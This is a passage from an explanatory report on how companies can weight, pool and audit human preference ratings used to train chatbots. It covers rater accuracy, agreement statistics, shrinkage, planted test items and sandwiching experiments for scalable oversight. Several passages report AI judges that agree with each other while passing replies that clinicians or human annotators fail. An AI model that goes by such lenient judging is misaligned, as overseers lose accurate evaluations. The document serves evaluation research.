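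Raters who use the same AI assistant can also agree because it influenced them all in the same way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial this small can't establish much, but if the critique did pull the scores together, it replaced random error with shared error. Companies should therefore record each rater's choice before showing any AI criticism, and keep both that choice and any revision.

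### Extending a few experts with an AI judge

Another option is to have a few experts teach an AI judge, which then rates everything else. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes such a system from the company Forum AI. Senior experts judge examples and explain their reasoning in interviews, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers, and developers adjust the AI judge until its labels match the experts'.

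Forum AI tested this on AI answers about the news. Two experts who hadn't written the standards sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and agreed well (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). On new examples, the AI judge had an F1 score of 0.81 against the experts' final labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. On whether answers were politically neutral, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 score was 0.86.

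These results suggest that an AI judge can apply clear written standards to a familiar kind of material. The paper's comparison doesn't establish its stronger claim, that encoding experts' reasoning is the critical step and that better prompts can't replace it. The two rival systems were AI agents that had to invent a way of rating sources from a short description, without seeing any expert labels. They produced scales from 1 to 5 and had little chance of reproducing the categories and formula that the experts used. A fairer test would give the rival systems the same labeled examples but not the standards from the interviews.

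The system was also much less successful at judging whole answers, which is what preference data requires. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores, though the rival systems did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. Forum AI has an interest in the result, and it acknowledges in its paper that a different panel of experts might have set different standards. If the experts share an error, the judge will repeat it in every rating. Since the standards come from cases the experts understood, an output unlike any of those cases could be as unfamiliar to the judge as to them.

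### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers about structural engineering. It has ten engineers whose experience covers most of the questions, and it can hire any number of skilled generalists. It first records each engineer's experience and sorts the pairs into groups, and one engineer corrects the sorting. The numbers in each group are invented.

| Type of comparison | Pairs | Who judges each pair | What they do | Engineers' hours |
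|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation can settle it | 200 | Software and one engineer | The engineer confirms that the calculation answers the user's question | 17 |
| Familiar type of case | 500 | The two engineers with the closest histories | Check the parts, choose, then take a second look | 238 |
| Mostly a forecast, such as future steel prices | 200 | Five generalists, plus one engineer for 50 of the pairs | Choose and state their confidence | 2 |
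| Unlike anything the engineers have handled | 100 | Three engineers with different backgrounds | Choose or decline, and explain why in writing | 100 |

The hours are rough estimates based on the lawyers' median times. Completing a checklist for both answers and then choosing takes about 2 × 4.7 + 1.9 = 11.3 minutes, and the plan adds three minutes for the second look. It allows five minutes to confirm a calculation and 20 minutes for each judgment of an unfamiliar pair. The total is 357 hours, or about 36 per engineer. At $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues assumed for most of their lawyers, this would cost about $45,000. If all ten engineers judged every pair the way the plan handles familiar cases, each would need 238 hours.

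For the 500 familiar pairs, each engineer works alone and sees the answers in random order, without the model's name. They mark each checklist question as right, wrong or beyond their knowledge, then choose an answer and state their confidence. For a random half of the pairs, they then see an AI assistant's sources and calculations, but not its verdict. For the other half, they reconsider without this help. Test items in both halves would show whether the assistant improves accuracy more than a second look does, which Dong and colleagues' design couldn't show.

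If an engineer declines a pair, it goes to the engineer whose history is the next closest match. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study skipped about 9% of tasks on average. At that rate, around 90 of the 1,000 judgments on familiar pairs might be reassigned. If three engineers decline the same pair, it moves to the unfamiliar group.

The 100 unfamiliar pairs take more than a quarter of the engineers' time, and the engineers' choices on them will still be the least reliable. The company should label these pairs as unfamiliar in its records and keep the written explanations, which may show that all three engineers relied on the same assumption. If the company can do more work on these pairs, simulating the proposed designs for ten randomly chosen pairs would be more useful than asking a fourth engineer about all 100.

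## How much weight should each rater's judgment get?

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, a company has to combine their choices. Giving better raters more weight helps if the company knows who is better at judging that type of case. The company often doesn't know this when the outputs are unfamiliar, and equal weights are then usually safer.

### What a majority vote can do

If nine raters each pick the better answer 60% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. With 99 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 38% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further.

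This arithmetic assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it fails when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the nine raters are each right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 30% of the time on misleading pairs, where the worse answer sounds more confident, and that 40% of pairs are misleading. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right on only 63% of pairs because it gets nine in ten of the misleading ones wrong. With 99 raters, the majority would be right on about 60%, no better than a single rater. As with averages of forecasts, a company can't predict how much it will gain by pooling judgments if it knows only how accurate the individual raters are.

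### How much more an accurate rater should count

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. An expert who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two generalists who are each right 60% of the time pick B.

A rater who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to pick A if A is better as if B is better. This ratio is 9 for the expert and 1.5 for each generalist. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so the odds in favor of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote then has the weight:

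w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expert gets a weight of 2.20 and each generalist 0.41, so the expert outvotes the two generalists combined. Six generalists would all have to agree to outvote the expert. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Now suppose the same three people judge unfamiliar cases, and each is right 60% of the time. The table shows how often their combined verdict is right.

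| How the company combines the votes | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights from familiar cases | 90% | 60% |
| Equal weights | 79% | 65% |

The old weights do worse on unfamiliar cases because they let the expert overrule two people who are just as accurate on those cases. If the generalists are each right 60% of the time, following the expert beats a majority vote only if the expert is right more than 69% of the time. A weight should therefore depend on the type of case as well as the rater. The kidney specialist might get a weight of 2.20 for questions about dialysis and 0.41 for questions about heart valves.

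Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used the same multiplication to combine feedback from simulated trainers, who told a program whether its moves in a small Pac-Man game were right. Once the program had learned to reverse bad advice, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. But when the researchers fixed the assumed accuracy at 80% for everyone, trainers whose true accuracy was very different severely harmed the program's learning. The researchers suggest estimating reliability separately for different groups of situations, to help detect trainers who are unreliable only in some of them.

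### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A company seldom knows how accurate its raters are. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates their accuracy from the ratings alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference data.

Each rater has a table of error rates, which records how often they pick A, pick B or call a tie when A is really better, when B is better, and when the two are equal. Since nobody knows which answers are really better, the method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and fills in each rater's table as if the guess were correct. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability that A is better in each comparison, multiplying as above. It repeats these two steps until the numbers barely change. In the example with the expert and two generalists, A has an 80% chance of being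 better, so in the next round the comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the expert and 0.2 for each generalist.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal who is right. A simpler version, with no ties and a single accuracy for each rater, shows how it works. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters make independent errors, the share of pairs on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies:

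2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Three raters give three such equations, which can be solved for the first rater:

d₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The expert agrees with each generalist on 58% of pairs, and the generalists agree with each other on 52%. So d₁² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 and d₁ is 0.8, which gives the correct value of 90% for the expert's accuracy.

However, the equations have a second solution, in which the expert is right 10% of the time and the generalists 40%. Ruling it out requires assuming that raters are mostly better than chance. The same ambiguity arises in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which uses a reward model that can give raters negative weights. When most raters were reliable, the model learned the right direction in about 99% of simulated settings. All raters have equal weight early in training, so the majority sets the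 direction. If most raters are consistently wrong, the model can learn a reversed reward, giving positive weights to the raters who are wrong and negative weights to those who are right.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on two public collections of preference data, one of them with 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. In that collection, their method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under ordinary pooling. They dropped the ties, gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed, and trained language models on the result. On a benchmark of answers to user requests, one model's length-adjusted win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Dropping the comparisons raters felt least confident about raised it only to 36.1%. Scores on most of their other tests also improved, but an AI judge picks the winners on these benchmarks, so the gains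 don't show that the inferred answers were correct.

Estimates of this kind are also less dependable when raters choose between only two answers. *REALM* describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability while training a language model. In its simulations with two answer options, the method gave an estimate of 0.28 for a rater whose true reliability was 0.9, although it still ranked the raters correctly. With three to five options, the estimates for such raters were between 0.81 and 0.99.

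### When the lone expert is right

Agreement is a poor guide when the raters who agree share an error. Suppose the two generalists trained together and now agree on 90% of pairs. Each is still right 60% of the time, with both right on 55% of pairs, both wrong on 35%, and split on 10%. The expert still agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs.

The formula above now gives the expert an accuracy of 59% and the generalists 95%. A company that used these estimates would side with the generalists whenever they agreed with each other, and it might stop hiring the expert. Its verdicts would be right on 64% of pairs, compared with 90% if it followed the expert alone.

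If the company had known the right answers to some of these pairs, it could have seen that the second generalist's agreement adds almost nothing to the first's judgment. When both pick B, the odds that they are right are only 55 to 35, which gives them a combined weight of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for one generalist alone.

Some training methods also discount the lone expert. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate the chance that each recorded choice is correct from two things, the rater's estimated reliability and the language model's own prediction. Suppose they currently estimate that an expert is right 80% of the time, and the expert picks an answer that the model gives a 10% chance of being better. The chance that the expert is right is then:

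(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The training target is therefore only about 31%, up from the model's 10%, whereas ordinary training would push it towards 100%. The expert's estimated reliability also falls, so their next dissenting choice will count for even less.

Cao and colleagues want the model to learn one collective preference, so they treat even structured disagreement as noise. They prove that their method recovers raters' true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences, but a company that needs human judgments of unfamiliar outputs doesn't have such a model.

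Another proposal is to weight raters by their consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether people make the same choice at different times, under different wordings and with the answers in a different order. These checks would expose careless raters even when nobody knows the correct answers. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass them all, and an expert who learned something between sessions might fail.

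### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests experts directly instead of relying on their agreement. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke recalls early applications at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical center, and influential work on nuclear safety in the 1990s. Experts in such studies estimate uncertain quantities, such as how often a valve will fail. They also answer calibration questions, which TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* defines as questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts should not. These serve the same purpose as test items for raters.

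For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the expected numbers of true values in these ranges over 20 calibration questions are 1, 9, 9 and 1, from the lowest range to the highest.

The model scores statistical accuracy as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges are much too narrow, scores about 0.0001. A second score, for information, is higher when an expert concentrates probability in narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Information scores differ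 much less between experts than accuracy scores do, so narrow ranges can't make up for often missing the true value.

People who choose between two chatbot answers don't give ranges, so a company can't use this formula directly. It could follow the same principle by measuring raters' accuracy on test items and putting the results into the log-odds formula.

The worked example with the expert and two generalists suggests that test items should resemble the real work. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) tested this with Cooke's model in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, comparing weights from relevant calibration questions with weights from "irrelevant" ones, which most people would consider outside the field of interest. The two sets of weights performed about the same. Both beat equal weights on the score that combines statistical accuracy with information, but not on statistical accuracy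 alone.

This may not show that a company could test its heart-valve raters on kidney questions, or on anything else. If relevant questions gave no advantage in statistical accuracy either, the two kinds of question may have done equally well because neither helped much. Cooke's model also rewards knowing how wide to make one's ranges, a habit that might carry over between fields, but a rater who must choose between two doses needs to know which dose is right.

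Hemming and colleagues found that the experts in their study could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and that performance on one set of irrelevant questions didn't accurately predict performance on others. They therefore recommend weighting experts equally when an analyst can't find relevant calibration questions.

Whether a rater's weight should carry over to a new subject probably depends on what made the rater accurate. Forecasters who did well on one social science project tended to do well on others, so a forecasting score from one topic may be useful on the next. But forensic examiners' scores in their own field did not predict their scores in other fields. The worked example is a better guide to tasks like the forensic examiners', such as checking a dose or a proof.

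### A reliability parameter for each rater and domain

A reward model can also learn weights while it learns scores. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula gives each rater a reliability β for each pair of answers. The log-odds that the rater picks answer A over answer B are β(rA − rB), where rA and rB are the answers' scores, so the log-odds weight of the rater's choice is β times the size of the score gap. If the gap is 1.39 points, a cardiologist with β = 1 picks the better answer 80% of the time, and a kidney specialist with β = 0.29 picks it 60% of the time. For a given prediction error, training corrects the score gap in proportion to β, so a rater with a β near zero barely affects the scores.

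Daniels-Koch and Freedman use "the expertise problem" to mean the problem of choosing both raters and comparisons well when β can't be observed. In their simulation, β was highest at the center of each rater's region and fell off smoothly with distance. They found that sending each comparison to the best-suited rater helped. They then also tried pairing similar behaviors, so that both would fall within one rater's region. This raised the reward from 890 to 950 on the walking task but lowered it from 756 to 580 on the pole-balancing task, perhaps because many of the similar pairs were uninformative. Mixing similar pairs with pairs on which several reward models disagreed gave 939 on walking and 794 on pole-balancing. They ran each method five times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

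Since 2022, researchers have worked on estimating β. Separate estimates for each topic are an older idea. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes models with an expertise value for every pair of annotator and topic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the fixed number with a function of recorded characteristics. Hosseini and colleagues describe work by Czempin and colleagues, who learn a reward model and context-dependent expertise together but use a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the model to keep.

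*REALM* also estimates each rater's reliability separately for each task. When only one of three simulated raters was reliable on each task, its largest gain was on a test combining three sets of questions. It reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for training that ignored who gave each label. The method was given the task each question came from. A company using it would first have to sort its comparisons into types, and a question about a dialysis patient with a heart valve could belong to two types.

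Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also consider the cost of asking raters. Their algorithm decides at each step whether to ask anyone and, if so, whether to choose an expensive expert or a cheaper, less reliable rater. It did better than methods that ask for feedback only during a fixed period at the start. They kept the problem small enough to calculate probabilities exactly, which would be impossible for the reward model of a large chatbot. They write that almost all deployed systems still assume all feedback comes from a single person.

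One reason may be the amount of data needed. A company with 100 raters and 20 types of case would have to estimate 2,000 accuracies, one for each rater on each type of case. With 30 test items for each, it would need 60,000 answers, and an accuracy estimate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Even perfect weights often improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose five independent raters are right 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. A simple majority is right 84.0% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the rater's true accuracy raises this to 85.4%. Errors in estimating the weights could easily erase that 1.4-point gain.

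Gains can be even smaller on real data. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated a single reliability score for each of 4,091 workers who had judged which of two faces was older. Their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The workers' employer had already removed people who failed easy test items, which may explain the small gain. On a smaller dataset of judgments about the difficulty of reading passages, the gain was larger, from 68.0% to 69.6%.

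Estimating each rater's reliability helps more when many raters are careless. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the plain model got much worse, while the methods that estimate reliability held up better. *REALM* reports a similar result with real workers, chosen from the most and least reliable in a pool that had labeled comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. A model trained on their majority votes was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the Dawid–Skene model and 73.1% for *REALM*'s own method. For labels from trained raters of similar quality, the methods differed by only about a point.

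A company has good reason to remove careless raters, and less reason to set precise weights for the rest. But careful raters may still differ widely in accuracy when only some of them know the field. Weights could help most in that case, if the company has test items from the field.

### What to do with only a few test items

A rater who gets all five test items right has an observed accuracy of 100% and, by the log-odds formula, an infinite weight. Yet someone who is right 70% of the time will get five out of five about one time in six. Shrinkage deals with this by moving each rater's result towards the group average, and moving it further when there is less data. The estimate is:

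estimate = ω × own result + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true accuracy between raters, and V is the variance that chance adds to one rater's result. V shrinks as the number of test items grows, so ω rises towards 1.

Suppose the group's average accuracy is 70%, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a rater gets 9 of 10 test items right. Then V is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021 and τ² is 0.08² = 0.0064, so ω is 0.23.

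| Test items | ω | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 75% | 1.08 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 80% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 85% | 1.74 |

Without shrinkage, this rater would get a weight of 2.20 in every row and could outvote two average raters, who get 0.85 each, after only 10 items.

In Huang and colleagues' results, the lowest reliability scores came mainly from raters who had labeled very few comparisons, so a company that acted on those scores might dismiss people for having done little work. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested shrinkage on 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, using a reward model to predict each person's scores. The typical error was 25.5 points when one formula converted the model's output into scores for everyone, 23.7 with a separate formula for each person, and 23.3 after shrinking those formulas towards the average. This adjustment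 corrects for how people use a rating scale but didn't change which of two answers came out ahead, so the result doesn't show that shrunken accuracy estimates would improve choices between answers.

If the kidney specialist has answered only four test items about heart valves, the company should shrink that result towards similar specialists' average on heart-valve items. Shrinking it towards the specialist's own score on kidney questions would repeat the error in the worked example. If the company has no heart-valve results for individual specialists, ω is zero and all similar specialists get the same weight.

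Even then, the company needs to know whether the group is better than chance, because pooling the judgments of raters who are right 45% of the time makes the result less accurate. Group accuracy is much easier to measure than individual accuracy. If 20 raters each answer 10 different test items of the same type, their 200 answers give the group's accuracy to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 60% from 45%, but the answers give almost no information about which of the 20 is best.

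## How can the ratings be audited when the right answer is unknown?

A company can measure how often its raters agree without knowing the right answer. High agreement shows that the ratings are reliable, meaning that similar raters would probably make the same choices, but not that they are valid, meaning that they track what the company wants to measure, such as correctness. If all the raters always prefer the longer answer, they will agree perfectly even if length is unrelated to correctness.

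In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports how well experts predicted the results of web page tests, in which companies show each of two versions to a random share of visitors. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of such tests looked at screenshots from 50 of them and predicted which version had won. They agreed with one another fairly well, but only 48.5% of their predictions were right, and only 49.3% of their most confident ones. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Dooskin's company sells an AI tool for this task, so it benefits from showing that people are bad at it, and 50 tests are too few to rule out a little skill. But the experts clearly agreed with one another much more than with the results.

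### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 80. If each calls 50 answers safe, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If each calls 90 safe, pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. In the second case, the raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance, because they never call the same answer unsafe.

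Kappa can also be low for good ratings when nearly every item deserves the same label. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), annotators agreed 97.6% of the time on one question, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.324. A company should report raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

When the two items in each comparison are shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Experts who compared AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.16. They compared only ten pairs of reports.

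### When AI judges agree with one another

AI judges can agree closely with one another without agreeing with people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) studied this in astronomy. Several systems wrote research questions based on papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read summaries of later papers and decided whether researchers had answered each question, partly addressed it, asked it without answering it, or ignored it. Two human raters and five AI models labeled the same 90 questions.

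| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professional human rater and each AI model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert human rater and each AI model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| The two newest AI models | 0.60 |

Checking only the newest models against each other would have made the labels look more than three times as reliable as the human comparison suggests. However, the non-expert was Mao and the professional rater was a paid annotation team, so the human kappa of 0.17 doesn't measure how well two astronomers would agree. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, and the highest came from two older models that almost never used the label "answered".

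Mao concludes that the labels were too vague, especially about when a question counts as answered. If so, better raters wouldn't solve the problem. The company should rewrite its instructions until careful people agree on the labels, and only then test whether an AI judge agrees with them.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) checked AI judges against independent clinicians. A program deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, and four AI models replied to what remained. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. Four AI judges from different companies assessed all 200 replies, and two clinicians assessed 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts.

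The AI judges agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.65. Each judge passed between 66% and 84% of the 50 replies, while the two clinicians passed 52% and 70%. All four judges passed 31 of these replies, but the stricter clinician failed 26% of those 31.

The two clinicians' ratings had a kappa of only 0.47, and just one AI judge was clearly more lenient than the more lenient clinician. The study is therefore better evidence that agreement between AI judges can't replace a check by clinicians than of how lenient the judges are. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) likewise found that AI judges of legal reasoning were consistent with one another but not with human annotators.

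### Consistent people who are wrong

*What do the experts know?* (Martire, Growns and Navarro, 2018) shows how to measure consistency and accuracy separately. The researchers asked 18 handwriting examiners who do court work and 77 novices to estimate how many US adults have each of 60 handwriting features, such as a printed "z" made with two strokes. The researchers had early access to a national database and ran the study just before its release, so they knew the right answers but the participants couldn't look them up.

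The experts' estimates were off by 21 percentage points on average and the novices' by 26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by about 25. The experts were also more consistent than the novices.

For each participant, the researchers estimated how much of the error followed a regular pattern, such as guessing too high, and how much was scatter. One participant gave middling answers to almost everything, while another's answers followed the true frequencies but varied widely around them. The first had the lower average error, although the second arguably knew more. A company that averages several raters would gain more from people like the second, because their scatter would largely cancel out.

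### An audit in six steps

No single check can replace a complete set of right answers, but several checks can each find a different problem.

| Step | Failure it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Group items by distance from the raters' experience | A fall in accuracy that the overall average hides | Cases that look familiar but aren't |
| Put test items in every group | Low accuracy where someone knows the answer | Errors on questions that nobody can answer yet |
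| Plant known errors | Failure to notice particular faults | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Repeat some items | Careless or unstable choices | Mistakes that a rater makes every time |
| Send a random sample to scarcer experts with more time | Errors that the ordinary raters share | Errors that the experts share too |
| Recheck old ratings when outcomes or proofs arrive | Errors that everyone made at the time | Errors about ideas that nobody tried |

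Suppose raters are right on 85% of 900 familiar pairs and 55% of 100 unfamiliar ones. Their overall accuracy is 82%, which looks fine despite their poor accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs. Test items taken only from the familiar pairs would give an even higher figure, about 85%, so each group needs its own test items.

Raters should not be able to recognize test items. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, hides samples with known answers among real police evidence, using invented suspects and ordinary packaging. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. The paper also describes a 1977 study in which crime laboratories made more errors on hidden samples than on announced ones.

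The audit also needs to count the items that raters decline to judge. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that one laboratory's firearms examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly ruled out a gun in 51 hidden test cases. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 31% of comparisons where the same gun had fired both items, and in 74% where different guns had. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" was often a reasonable answer. Still, an audit that counted only wrong answers would give the examiners a perfect score without showing how rarely they could rule out a gun.

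Companies can create test items when real ones are scarce. Chang and colleagues instructed AI agents to do the same task at two levels of quality, and treated the record produced under the better instructions as the right choice. The majority of human annotators agreed with that choice on 73.3% of 150 pairs. Two AI models then removed pairs on which they disagreed with the intended choice, and human agreement rose to 84.6% on the remaining 104. Because some disagreement remained even after this filtering, someone should check such items before using them to score raters. Results that are about to be published, like the handwriting database, are a better source of test items.

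Even experienced reviewers miss many planted errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* a paper with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.58 on average, and short training courses helped only slightly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all 11 systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they used. An audit that plants errors only by changing words or numbers would not reveal this weakness.

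Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a company should plant both. It also needs to count false alarms, as *To Err Is Human* (2025) did for an AI tool that checks research papers. The tool found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 83.2% of the 316 mistakes it reported in a separate set of papers.

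Planted errors can also fail to create the intended problem. Afrasyab examined 33 of the shortened medical messages and found that 14 could still be answered safely without the missing text. Even well-made errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Tampered ML* calls its accuracy figures optimistic because real research proposals can have several interacting flaws. Altered answers should stay out of the training data, much as *rTaste* never uses its altered experiments as results.

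Another test is to attach the wrong evidence. Mao gave an AI judge each astronomy question with papers retrieved for a different question. The judge still classified 20% of the questions as ones researchers had engaged with, compared with 74% when it had the right papers. A company could swap the sources under a chatbot's answer and see whether raters still approve the answer.

Repeating items can test whether a rater is consistent, even when the right answer is unknown. One person in the data behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Choices may also drift during a shift, so some repeats should come early and others late. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this drift.

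Passing this consistency check is weak evidence that ratings are accurate. Dooskin ran an AI panel twice and compared the verdicts on 31 web-page tests where the panel was unanimous. The two runs matched on all 31, but the panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with the real results no better than chance, as measured by kappa.

If a company has scarcer experts check a sample of the ratings, the sample should include items on which the ordinary raters agreed, because raters who share an error also agree. All 12 raters in the *EduPanel* study accepted the same wrong explanation of DNA copying, so reviewing only disagreements would have missed it. The experts should work without seeing the earlier ratings. If they reverse 12 of 100 randomly chosen ratings, the company can estimate that they would reverse about 12% of the whole set, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

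AI reviewers are cheaper but can disagree widely about how many ratings are wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one AI model confirmed 191 errors in the test portion of a well-known preference dataset. At least two of three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that breaking a hard research question into parts may still leave human experts disagreeing about some of them. The company should record items as unresolved when experts disagree, rather than force a majority verdict.

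A company can check ratings against **later outcomes** only if it keeps the original ratings unchanged, with their dates. In August 2026, Mao finalized a list of 200 AI-written research questions and plans to score them against papers published from 2027 to 2030. The same approach would work for ratings of research plans or of proofs nobody has checked yet.

Some outcomes are themselves unreliable. In Dooskin's main collection, 148 of the 336 web-page tests with a recorded winner had differences small enough to be due to chance. A company that treated those winners as right answers could penalize raters for good judgments.

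### How many test items an audit needs

Suppose a company wants to find out whether accuracy falls from 85% on familiar items to 70% on unfamiliar ones. The approximate number of test items it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118, or about 120 items in each group.

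Smaller falls in accuracy take far more items to detect. A fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 in each group. With only 30 in each, the company could reliably detect a drop only if accuracy fell to about 54% or lower.

The Houston laboratory aims for hidden tests equal to about 5% of its firearms casework. At that rate, a company would need 2,400 ratings in a group to collect 120 test results. The 100 unfamiliar pairs in the earlier structural engineering example would give only five results. The company would have to use a much higher share of test items for unfamiliar work, or combine results from several projects.

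The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 20 people the same six questions produces 120 answers, but if one question misleads everybody, it produces 20 errors at once. Dooskin's experts show how much this matters. The correlation between their votes on the same web-page test was 0.54, so the 15 votes were worth only about as much as this many independent ones:

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

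The study collected 740 answers, but by this measure they held about as much information as 90 independent ones. Using many different test items is therefore better than giving the same few to more people.

### Testing non-experts while experts can still check them

Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can supervise a model on work they couldn't judge alone. The model is "sandwiched" between the non-experts and a group of experts who can assess its work reliably. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the non-experts supervise the model using a method such as an AI critic. Researchers then compare the result with that of expert supervision.

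The same design works for ratings. Suppose kidney specialists choose the better answer about heart valves 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI assistant, while cardiologists choose it 85% of the time. The assistant has closed (75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 60% of the gap between the two groups.

Real gains have often been smaller. Two experiments described earlier resemble sandwiching, except that the researchers already had reference answers. In Xu and colleagues' study, AI help closed only about 14% of the gap between people's accuracy on the hardest questions and a perfect score. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the combined human and AI verdicts had about a fifth fewer errors when people were shown evidence.

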